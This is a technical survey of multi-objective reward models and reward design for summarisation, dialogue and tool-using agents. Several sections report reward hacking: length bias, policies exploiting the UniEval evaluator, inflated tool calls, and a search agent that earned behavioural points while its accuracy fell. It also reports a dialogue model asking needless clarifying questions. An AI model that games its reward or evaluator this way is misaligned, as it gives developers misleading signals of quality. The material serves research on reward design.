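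The original HelpSteer dataset had one annotator per response. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 people, had at least three of them rate each response, and discarded roughly half of all annotations. The final set has 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. On the RewardBench benchmark, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model picked the better response in 88.8% of cases after training on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.1% when the same model was trained on the original. HelpSteer2 also has stronger and more varied responses, so better annotation may explain only part of the gain.

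| Attribute | Annotator agreement (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Helpfulness and correctness measure nearly the same thing in HelpSteer2, so the reward model's five heads provide fewer than five independent signals. HelpSteer2 ranks responses by $0.65\times\text{helpfulness}+0.8\times\text{correctness}+0.45\times\text{coherence}$, leaving out the two style attributes. A response rated 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 4 for coherence scores 6.95, slightly more than the 6.80 it would score if its helpfulness and correctness ratings were swapped.

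Ratings also avoid the arbitrary prompt-by-prompt shift in Bradley-Terry scores. If annotators apply the scale consistently, a correctness rating of 3 means the same thing for every prompt, so ratings are better suited to gates with a fixed threshold.

Adding heads doesn't necessarily make a reward model better at ranking responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a model with only a helpfulness head reached 93.0% on RewardBench, against 92.4% with all five heads. The paper also compared training on ratings with training on pairwise choices between the same responses. The choices held some information that the ratings lacked, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Training on ratings and then on choices, weighted by the strength of each preference, gave 93.7%, compared with 92.7% for the same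 choices without the ratings stage. The main benefit of several heads is therefore that developers can inspect and reweight them.

### ArmoRM step by step

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that combines many heads with a learned gate. They gathered eight datasets with 19 rated objectives, including five attributes from HelpSteer, five that GPT-4 had rated in UltraFeedback, five for code and a yes/no safety label. They rescaled every rating to a range from 0 to 1. Some objectives overlapped, such as helpfulness in HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, but they gave each its own head because different judges had followed different guidelines.

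They started with an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model and froze it. They ran it once over the data, saved its internal states and fitted the 19 heads by ordinary linear regression on a CPU.

Most of the heads turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity, and a gate with non-negative weights would pass that bias on to the final score. The team therefore corrected each head:

$$r_k'=r_k-\lambda_k\,r_{\text{verbosity}},$$

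with $\lambda_k$ chosen so that $r_k'$ has zero correlation with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback. They used rank correlation. With ordinary linear correlation $\rho$, the solution would be $\lambda_k=\rho\,\sigma_k/\sigma_v$, where $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_v$ are the standard deviations of the head and the verbosity score. If $\rho=0.6$, $\sigma_k=0.1$ and $\sigma_v=0.2$, then $\lambda_k=0.3$. A long answer that scores 0.80 with verbosity 0.7 falls to 0.59, while a shorter one that scores 0.74 with verbosity 0.4 falls to 0.62 and now wins. The correction is the same for every prompt, including those that call for a long answer.

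ArmoRM's gate was trained last, on pairwise choices from ten datasets, with everything else frozen. ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its frozen network and 89.3% for a 340-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2. It was more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model on hard chat pairs (76.8% against 65.1%) but less accurate on easy ones (96.9% against 99.4%). The heads and the gate were trained on additional data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the architecture.

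Researchers still use ArmoRM. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses its 19 existing outputs as objectives, and *reward-lens* (2026) compares its internals with those of Skywork, a reward model that gives a single score. In Skywork, the gap between two responses' scores reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network, whatever quality the pair tested. In ArmoRM this happened earlier on average and varied far more from pair to pair, which may be because its gate changes the weights with the prompt. The typical gap was 4 to 10 points for Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. A developer who replaced Skywork with ArmoRM without adjusting the KL coefficient would make the reward about a hundred times weaker relative to the penalty.

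### How length gets into every head

All the heads of a shared network use the same features. If one feature tracks response length, and longer responses got higher ratings in the training data, every head can lower its error by relying on that feature. Averaging the heads doesn't remove the bias, because they all err in the same direction.

ArmoRM subtracts the bias afterwards. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to keep it out during training. Their reward model has a quality head $r^Q$ and a length head $r^L$ on shared features. With $\Delta$ for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, $\ell$ for length in tokens and $\rho$ for correlation across a training batch, the loss is

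$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta r^Q+\Delta r^L\big)+\lambda_L\Big(\big|\rho(r^Q,\ell)\big|-\rho(r^L,\ell)\Big)+\lambda_O\,\big|w_Q^\top w_L\big|.$$

The first term trains the sum of the two heads to predict the annotators' choices. The second pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one. The third pushes the two heads' weights towards being orthogonal. Normalising the weights prevents the quality head from reducing these penalties by shrinking to zero. After training, the developers discard the length head and use only $r^Q$ as the reward.

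On held-out choices, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 with the ordinary reward model to 0.01 with ODIN's quality head, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But much of the length bias remained. When annotators had preferred the shorter response, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still below chance. Annotators chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. Together, these figures imply that the ordinary reward model favoured the longer response in about 78% of pairs and ODIN's quality head in about 73%. One likely reason is that the penalty measures correlation across many prompts, which does not rule out a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

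The policies were trained starting from Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. When responses averaged more than 210 tokens, GPT-4 rated policies trained with the quality head higher than policies trained with an ordinary reward model that gave equally long responses. Eight student raters also preferred the policies trained with the quality head at matched lengths.

Length is only one of the shortcuts a policy can find. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained reward models on one set of prompts and policies on another, then scored the policies with a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. With ODIN as the reward, that score fell during PPO training. Their own model, SMORM, adds HelpSteer2's attribute ratings to ordinary choices by training both kinds of head on one network:

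$$-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top[f_\theta(x,y_c)-f_\theta(x,y_r)]\big)\big]+\mathbb E\,\big\|W_M^\top f_\theta(x,y)-s\big\|^2.$$

SMORM's score kept rising throughout training, even when only the choice-trained head $w_S$ supplied the reward. The ratings had apparently improved the features this head relies on. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a high score from $w_S$ guarantees a minimum for the average of the attribute heads, though a single attribute can still be low.

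SMORM also needs far less data than ArmoRM. An 8-billion-parameter version with a gate modelled on ArmoRM's scored 90.4% on RewardBench's four main categories, the same as ArmoRM. SMORM used 20,000 rated responses and 80,000 pairs, while ArmoRM used about 585,000 rated responses and a million pairs. SMORM started from a newer Llama model, which may partly explain why it needed less data.

### One score for mixed judgements

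Many preference datasets don't record why an annotator chose one response over another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context: anything that influenced the judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input. It can be the annotator's identity, or the objective the annotator had in mind. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average probability of winning against the alternatives:

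$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}P(a\text{ beats }b).$$

The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give any score to any response, and comparisons that cover all pairs equally. A response counts as beating itself half the time.

Suppose five annotators compare three responses to a question about mixing cleaning products. Response A gives full instructions, B gives a partial answer with a warning, and C refuses. Three annotators judge helpfulness and rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst. The other two judge safety and rank them B, C, A.

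| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count | Fitted Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | **0.63** | **0.31** |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | −1.24 |

Response A beats both B and C by three votes to two, but the reward model scores B highest because every annotator ranks B above C. If the developers had left out C, the refusal, A would score higher than B. The order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the annotators compared.

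Choices also don't show how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers a response's value by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. The average rises by 1.2 points, but a reward model trained on choices learns to score the response higher without the grant. A reward model trained on ratings with squared error would learn the average, provided that people use the scale in the same way. No method can always recover the average from choices alone. The problem is milder when the hidden differences are random noise that is similar for every response, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average value.

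The team tested this on Anthropic's preference data, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests, a reward model trained on helpfulness alone preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 52.4% of the time. Training on harmlessness alone cut the rate to 3.7%, but that model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. The pooled model still preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time.

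If the dataset records which objective each annotator judged, developers can simply train a separate score for each. Otherwise, the model can predict a distribution of scores for each response, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and minimise

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_c)-\mu(y_r)}{\sqrt{\sigma(y_c)^2+\sigma(y_r)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution suggests that annotators would disagree. Ranking responses by a pessimistic value, the 1st percentile, penalises those that some annotators would rate very low. In a variant that predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores, this cut the rate of harmful preferences from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss in helpfulness accuracy. Research on such models continues, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case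 of them.

### From fixed attributes to named principles

The same problem appeared in Nvidia's later datasets. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) replaced the attribute ratings with about 40,000 pairwise comparisons on general, science, coding and multilingual tasks. One contractor supplied the annotators for the multilingual tasks and another for the rest. When the worse answer was padded, the accuracy of the reward model trained on the multilingual data dropped from 84.7% to 78.3%, while that of the model trained on the other three groups dropped from 84.6% to 59.8%. A model trained on all the data did worse on each benchmark than the better of these two.

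*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a successor from the same company, makes the criterion part of the reward model's input. A language model extracted yes/no principles, such as "clarity" or "avoidance of repetition", from annotators' written comments on the HelpSteer3 responses. It had to quote the supporting passage for each principle, and the team kept only principles that the other annotators had also raised in similar terms. About 100,000 of the 1.2 million extracted principles remained, 1,414 of them distinct. The reward model takes a prompt, a response and one principle, and its score is $\log P(\text{Yes})-\log P(\text{No})$. For example, if "Yes" has a probability of 90% and "No" 10%, the score is about 2.2.

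| Reward model, all built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One score, all HelpSteer3 choices | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| One score, general, science and code choices | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| One score, multilingual choices | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| Score for a named principle | **83.6** | **76.3** |
| The same model, with "accuracy of information" as the principle every time | 81.9 | 70.9 |

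Both benchmarks measure how often the better response gets the higher score. The model with named principles beat all three single-score models on both. Part of its lead comes from the testers choosing a suitable principle for each category of question. With one fixed principle, it still beat the pooled model but did not beat the best specialised model on either benchmark.

The team also trained a policy, Qwen3-32B, with a version of this reward model that reasons before it answers. The policy's score on the chat benchmark Arena Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 when trained with the pooled single-score model. Some of the gain may come from the reasoning, and the reasoning version takes over a hundred times as long per response. Each training prompt had only one principle attached, so a developer who wants several at once still needs a rule for combining them.

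### When to train separate models

Objectives can share a network even when their data don't overlap. ArmoRM's heads learned from datasets that shared few ratings, and the HelpSteer3 result is mainly evidence against sharing a score rather than sharing a network. When ratings are scarce, sharing a network can help a lot. Zhang and colleagues' attribute heads reached 66.0% on RewardBench when a 7-billion-parameter model learned from HelpSteer2 alone, and 79.9% when it also learned from 40,000 ordinary choices. Separate models make more sense when each objective has plenty of data and the objectives require different skills, such as judging tone in Korean and finding bugs in Python.

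Another reason to separate them is that they may need updating on different schedules. A company may revise its safety rules every month and its tone guidelines once a year. Retraining a shared network for the new safety rules changes the features that every head uses, so the tone scores change too, and any thresholds set on them need checking again. Refitting only the safety head on a frozen network avoids this and takes little compute, but the new head can use only what the network already represents.

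Independent errors matter most when one score is supposed to catch responses that exploit another. If five scorers have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.45. If half of the error variance is common to all five, that rises to 0.77. Heads on one network probably share much of their error, but separate networks trained on the same data may too. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, combining three reward models raised RewardBench accuracy from 64.2% to 65.2% with 40,000 pairs, and from 68.2% to 71.0% with 400,000. A safety model meant to override the helpfulness model's mistakes should therefore have its own annotators and, if possible, a different base model.

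## Reward designs for summarisation, dialogue and tool use

Summarisation, dialogue and tool use need different component rewards because models fail at them in different ways. A summary can contradict its source, a helpful-sounding reply can send a conversation in the wrong direction, and a well-formed tool call can refund the wrong order. In each task, some component rewards are much easier to satisfy than others, and models often satisfy them at the expense of the rest.

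### Summarisation: coverage, faithfulness and brevity

A good summary covers the main points of its source, says nothing the source doesn't support, and is short. A copy of the whole article fails only because it is too long, and a single vague sentence fails only because it leaves out the main points.

For years, researchers scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. Suppose the reference is "The council approved the new bridge on Monday". The false summary "The council rejected the new bridge on Monday" shares seven of its eight words and scores 0.88 on the single-word version of ROUGE. The accurate summary "Councillors have backed plans for the crossing" shares only "the" and scores 0.13.

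The references can also be wrong. In XSum, a standard dataset of BBC articles, the reference is the article's opening sentence and the source is the rest, so the reference often contains facts that the source lacks. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) had people check a sample of these references. The raters judged the reference fully supported by its source in only 23.6% of ratings. A reward for matching such references teaches the policy to add unsupported details.

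In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a reward model trained on human choices between summaries. Human judges preferred summaries from the policy trained with this reward model to summaries from a policy trained on ROUGE. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), judges also preferred the policy's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written references 61% of the time.

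A single preference score can still miss factual errors because annotators weigh accuracy against everything else they notice, so faithfulness usually gets its own scorer. Roit and colleagues ran an automatic faithfulness check on published summaries from Stiennon's model, and 94.6% passed, compared with 94.1% for an ordinary supervised summariser. The summaries from Stiennon's model were about a third longer.

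### Scoring faithfulness with an entailment model

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first supports the second. For summarisation, the first text is the source $x$ and the second is the summary $y$. Roit and colleagues used the logarithm of this probability as the reward at the last token and added the usual KL penalty at every token:

$$r_t=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb 1[t\text{ is last}]\,\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

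The logarithm gives clearly unsupported summaries a very large penalty. Before weighting, a probability of 0.95 gives a reward of −0.05, 0.5 gives −0.69 and 0.01 gives −4.6.

An 11-billion-parameter T5 model was trained on XSum with two settings. The setting with the weaker KL penalty also used a higher sampling temperature, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The human figures are the share of "yes" answers from three raters on each of 100 articles.

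| Measure | Supervised model | $\alpha=0.2$ | $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model accepts the summary | 63.9% | 83.2% | **94.7%** |
| Raters: supported by the source | 27.3% | 39.0% | **56.6%** |
| Raters: covers the main point | 61.6% | 70.6% | **78.0%** |
| Raters: concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | **61.0%** |
| ROUGE-1 | **45.3** | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

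ROUGE fell while every human rating except comprehensibility rose, which is further evidence against using ROUGE as the main reward here. The entailment model also scored summaries far too highly. Of the 39 summaries that most raters found unsupported, 28 contained a small addition, such as a job title that was not in the article, and the model had accepted most of these.

The policy became more faithful partly by saying less. The team examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict changed during training. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, such as what two people were arrested for, and in 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader. Raters still thought the large model's summaries covered the main point better than before. A 220-million-parameter model cut much more, raising its entailment score with summaries about half as long as the references.

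Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) explain in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* that entailment models often performed poorly when given a whole document at once. Newer scorers split the source into segments, test the summary against each and aggregate the results. Another approach generates questions from the summary, answers them from the source and compares the answers, but this takes several models and much more computation.

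Ye and colleagues' method combines two weak scorers without choosing weights. For each source, the language model writes two nearly identical summaries, for example the two most probable outputs of a single search procedure. One scorer measures sentence similarity with the source, and the other measures entailment. A pair enters the DPO training data only if both scorers prefer the same summary. Because the two summaries are so similar, the choice is more likely to reflect a difference in facts than in style. But the filter can't remove pairs that both scorers rank wrongly.

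### Scoring coverage and length

Dropping details can make a summary more faithful, so the reward also needs to measure coverage. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026), which deals with long documents that contain images, compares the keywords in a summary with key facts extracted from the source. Its reward gives this keyword score a weight of 0.5, an image score 0.2, and ROUGE and length 0.15 each. Coverage gets the largest weight because missing information was the most common failure in preliminary experiments. Keyword matching is deterministic and takes little compute, but a summary can contain all the right keywords and still connect them wrongly.

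*SUMONE* (2026) tests coverage more directly. It trains a model to summarise an AI agent's past work so that the agent can continue from the summary. A second, frozen model uses the summary to reconstruct hidden blocks of the original text. A grading model measures how much of each block the reconstruction recovered (recall) and how much of the reconstruction was correct (precision). A length penalty discourages the summariser from copying everything into the summary.

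*MaxIM* (2026) also summarises as an agent works, and rewards both sufficiency (keeping the information the task needs) and consistency with the source. It gives consistency the smaller weight so that it doesn't dominate. Otherwise, the reward would favour saying very little, since an empty summary contains no errors. Each summary also earns a discounted share of the rewards from later steps, because the agent can't recover information that an early summary dropped.

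Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, tested a combination of several rewards on news articles and on US bills. UniEval, an automatic evaluator, scored each summary for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Training on these scores alone made the summaries collapse in length, so the team added a fifth component:

$$R_{\text{length}}=\frac{1}{1+(d/16)^2}.$$

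Here $d$ is the difference between the summary's compression ratio (source length divided by summary length) and the average ratio for human summaries. The formula strongly discourages very short summaries but only weakly discourages padding. For example, if the human average is 14, a typical summary of a 700-word article has 50 words and scores 1. A 10-word summary scores 0.08, but a copy of the entire article still scores 0.60.

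The study used Qwen2.5-7B to compare two ways of combining the scores, an equally weighted sum and hypervolume optimisation (HVO). HVO calculates how far a summary is above the worst one in its group on each score, then multiplies these margins together.

| Dataset | Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | None | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.932 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
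| News | Weighted sum | 0.908 | 0.903 | 0.922 | **0.954** | 0.922 |
| News | HVO | **0.961** | **0.926** | **0.951** | 0.934 | **0.943** |
| US bills | None | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.820 | 0.948 | 0.892 |
| US bills | Weighted sum | 0.959 | 0.823 | 0.912 | **0.955** | 0.912 |
| US bills | HVO | **0.964** | **0.853** | **0.939** | **0.955** | **0.928** |

On the bills, the weighted sum raised the average score but lowered consistency below its level before training. Most of the gain came from fluency, which had the most room to improve. HVO avoided the drop in consistency, but UniEval supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so some of the gains may come from exploiting the evaluator.

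The objectives don't always conflict. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using a grading model to score quality and conciseness from 0 to 10. When the two scores were weighted equally, quality rose from 7.34 to 8.71 and conciseness from 7.35 to 9.49. Both could improve because the model's summaries were neither very good nor very short before training. Here too, the same model graded the summaries in both training and testing.

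### Dialogue: why single replies are the wrong unit

Dialogue rewards usually start with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, as in Llama 2, and may add a scorer for tone. These components conflict because refusing is the easiest way to be harmless and flattery is an easy way to sound friendly. OpenAI's safe-completions reduce the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by scoring the safety of the reply instead of how dangerous the request sounds. But scorers like these generally rate one reply at a time, and a user's goal often takes several turns to reach.

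In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Response A gives complete code, but the code also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. Response B asks which splitting method the user wants and how to handle errors. A grader that judges only helpfulness rates A higher because it looks more complete. A scorer that runs the code gives both responses zero, since A's code is wrong and B has none yet. Neither credits B for the correct program its questions lead to.

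CollabLLM instead scores a reply by the conversations likely to follow it. Let $h_j$ be the conversation up to the user's latest message, $m_j$ the model's reply, $f$ the turns that follow and $g$ the user's goal. The multiturn-aware reward is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j\mid h_j,g)=\mathbb E_{f}\big[R^*(h_j,m_j,f\mid g)\big],$$

where $R^*$ scores the whole conversation:

$$R^*=\text{task success}-\min(\lambda\times\text{tokens},\,1)+\text{engagement}.$$

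Task success is measured by comparing the final product with a known solution, for example by running tests on the code. The token penalty covers everything the user has to read and write, and is at most 1. A grading model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

A second language model plays the user to estimate the expectation. It is given the goal and imitates the user's writing style and habits, such as revealing requirements only gradually. The system simulates several short continuations of the conversation after each candidate reply, scores them with $R^*$ and averages the scores. As an invented example, suppose $\lambda=0.0002$. If every continuation of A ends in failing code after 1,600 tokens, with an engagement score of 0.4, A's reward is $0-0.32+0.4=0.08$. If two thirds of B's continuations end in working code, with an average of 1,200 tokens and an engagement score of 0.7, B's reward is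 $0.67-0.24+0.7=1.13$. A reply that contains no code, like B, can therefore receive the higher reward.

Wu and colleagues used the scores to rank replies for fine-tuning and DPO, and as the reward for PPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on document editing, coding and mathematics, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions, and a version trained with DPO on fresh conversations.

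| Measure | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document similarity to the target (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | **36.8** |
| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | **13.0%** |
| Correct mathematics answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | **16.5%** |
| Interactivity in document editing (0–100) | 46 | 62 | **92** |
| Tokens per document conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | **2,000** |

The interactivity score doubled, but the reward included a similar rating, so the smaller gains in task success are stronger evidence. BLEU is an overlap score like ROUGE and has the same weaknesses.

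Another experiment varied the number of simulated turns. Scoring task success, efficiency and engagement after one to three simulated turns worked better than scoring them on the immediate reply. The team recommends two turns, which captured most of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation, although every candidate reply still requires several simulated conversations.

Rewarding a model for asking good questions also leads it to ask unnecessary ones. On a separate set of questions about short passages, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also asked for clarification on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%.

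In a study with 201 people writing documents, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. The study required at least eight turns, so it provides little evidence about people who want a quick answer.

The reward has no component for harmlessness. A developer who adds one should be careful about averaging it over the conversation, because nine safe replies and one dangerous reply still average 0.9. The lowest safety score among the replies is a better measure.

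### Tool use: scoring a call piece by piece

To use a tool, a language model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and a value for each parameter, and a program runs the request. *MATCH* (2026) reviews the rewards researchers have used for tool use. Some give credit only for a completely correct result, some give partial credit for each part of the request, and some add penalties for calling tools too often or misusing them.

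Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, give partial credit. Their reward adds a format score and a correctness score:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{correct}},\qquad R_{\text{format}}\in\{0,1\},\quad R_{\text{correct}}\in[-3,3].$$

The format score is 1 if the output contains all the required sections (reasoning, tool call, reply) in the right order. For correctness, a program compares the model's calls with a set $G$ of known correct calls. It pairs them up in whichever way gives the highest total, then adds three scores:

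$$r_{\text{name}}=\frac{|N_G\cap N_P|}{|N_G\cup N_P|},\qquad r_{\text{param}}=\sum_{g\in G}\frac{|K_g\cap K_{p}|}{|K_g\cup K_{p}|},\qquad r_{\text{value}}=\sum_{g\in G}\#\{\text{correct values in }p\}.$$

$N_G$ and $N_P$ are the sets of tool names in the correct and predicted calls, $p$ is the predicted call paired with $g$, and $K_g$ and $K_p$ are their parameter names. The maximum total is $S_{\max}=1+|G|+\sum_g|K_g|$, and the final step rescales the result to run from −3 to 3:

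$$R_{\text{correct}}=6\cdot\frac{r_{\text{name}}+r_{\text{param}}+r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}}-3.$$

Suppose a customer of the online shop wants a refund to their card for the kettle in order 4417. The correct call is `issue_refund` with `order_id` 4417, `item` "kettle" and `method` "card". This is one call with three parameters, so $S_{\max}=1+1+3=5$. Suppose the model calls the right tool but leaves out `method` and adds an extra `amount` parameter. The tool name scores 1. The two calls share two of four distinct parameter names, which scores 0.5. Two values are correct, which scores 2. The total is 3.5, so correctness is $6\times3.5/5-3=1.2$, and valid formatting brings the reward to 2.2.

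| Output | Name | Parameter names | Values | Correctness | Format | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 1 | **4.0** |
| Correct except for order number 4471 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | **2.8** |
| `method` missing, `amount` added | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | **2.2** |
| Text reply with no call | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.0 | 0 | **−3.0** |

The second call would refund the wrong order, yet it gets a higher reward than the third, which might only produce an error message. If these four outputs formed one GRPO group, their advantages would be 0.93, 0.49, 0.26 and −1.68, so training would make the wrong refund more likely. Once the policy usually gets the call right, training discourages the same mistake. In a group with three correct calls and the wrong refund, the wrong refund has an advantage of −1.73. Partial credit thus helps the policy learn to make calls at all, and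 later it penalises the remaining errors.

*SpaceTools* (2025) uses an all-or-nothing reward for one of its baselines, which is 1 only if the format, tool name and arguments are all correct. The four outputs above would get advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. This never rewards the wrong refund, but the model learns nothing from it until some rollout gets everything right. Both designs need a known correct call for every step, so they penalise a different call that would have worked equally well.

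### What ToolRL's experiments found

Qian and colleagues trained four models on 4,000 examples with GRPO, using four rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, and tested them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a collection of tool-use problems. The third column shows the results of supervised training on the same examples. The last column shows the effect of adding a reward for longer reasoning. This reward rose from 0 to 1 as the reasoning approached 512 tokens.

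| Model | Untrained | Supervised | ToolRL reward | ToolRL plus length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4% | 40.7% | **46.2%** | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0% | 42.0% | **53.0%** | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 36.5% | **58.4%** | not reported |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 44.2% | 44.1% | **45.0%** |

The length reward made the reasoning longer, as intended, but it hurt both Qwen models tested. When none of the available tools suited the request, the smaller model recognised this only 4.5% of the time, down from 56.4%.

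The size of ToolRL's gains depends on the test. When He et al. used the same rewards and training examples but a newer version of the leaderboard, ordinary GRPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score only from 31.3% to 32.6% and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 34.6% to 36.3%. Their untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model also scored much higher than Qian's, so part of the original gain may have come from learning the required output format.

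He and colleagues also found that the correctness score levelled off after 25 to 30 training steps, while the format score stayed near zero until correctness had mostly stopped rising. This may be because correctness spans six points and format only one. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reuses this task to compare ways of turning several rewards into advantages.

Even a small bonus for using a tool can make a model call it much more often. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studies models that can zoom in on parts of an image. Adding 0.1 to the reward for correct answers that used the tool substantially increased tool calls, both on questions the model could already answer without zooming and on those it couldn't. Once a model answers most questions correctly, calling the tool every time is the easiest way to earn the bonus.

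### An agent that earned points without right answers

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes how a reward with several components failed on a 4-billion-parameter search agent. The agent answered factual questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. Rewarding correct answers alone had not taught it to search well, because it could also earn points by guessing from memory. Verma therefore added four behavioural components:

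$$R=\mathrm{F1}+w_g\,\text{grounding}-w_c\,\text{cost}-w_r\,\text{redundancy}-w_a\,\text{invalid actions}.$$

F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the agent's answer overlaps with the correct one. Grounding measures how much of the answer appears in the retrieved passages. The penalties apply to the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed calls.

Each component addressed a real problem, but the agent could earn the behavioural points without a correct answer. Suppose four rollouts all answer a hard question wrongly, so each has an F1 of zero. One copies a wrong name from a retrieved passage and earns 0.4 for its behaviour, while the other three earn 0.1. Standard GRPO gives the first rollout an advantage of 1.73, the same as it would give the only correct answer in a group of four. Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantage would be smaller but still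 positive. On questions it can't yet answer, the agent therefore learns only from the behavioural rewards.

At step 500, the agent answered an average of 26.8% of held-out questions exactly correctly. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding score to about 88%, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Verma describes the policy as searching a lot, although the log records about one query per question at this point. Searching once and copying an answer from the results would earn the grounding reward and keep the cost penalty low.

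At step 1,302, the outputs reached the length limit and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. He concluded that the reward's structure was the cause and changed it so that behavioural points counted only in proportion to correctness.

When the behavioural rewards were removed and only F1 remained, the agent made far too many searches, and the run collapsed by about step 600. Keeping the behavioural rewards but not linking them to correctness let the run last longer, though it performed worse than the linked version. It remains unclear which behavioural components matter most, because the run without grounding ran out of memory, Verma paused the run without the cost penalty, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started.

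The exact size of the accuracy drop is also uncertain because the project's early tests used only about 36 questions per dataset, so each dataset's result has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points. The final agent, trained with the revised reward, averaged 28.2% across six datasets, compared with 33.9% for Search-R1, a published 3-billion-parameter agent.

Raising the agent's turn limit to four produced one of the largest improvements, without a new reward. Accuracy increased by about 15 percentage points on questions that required several searches, which the agent had been failing because the previous limit cut it off.

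## Scaling and adding up the scores

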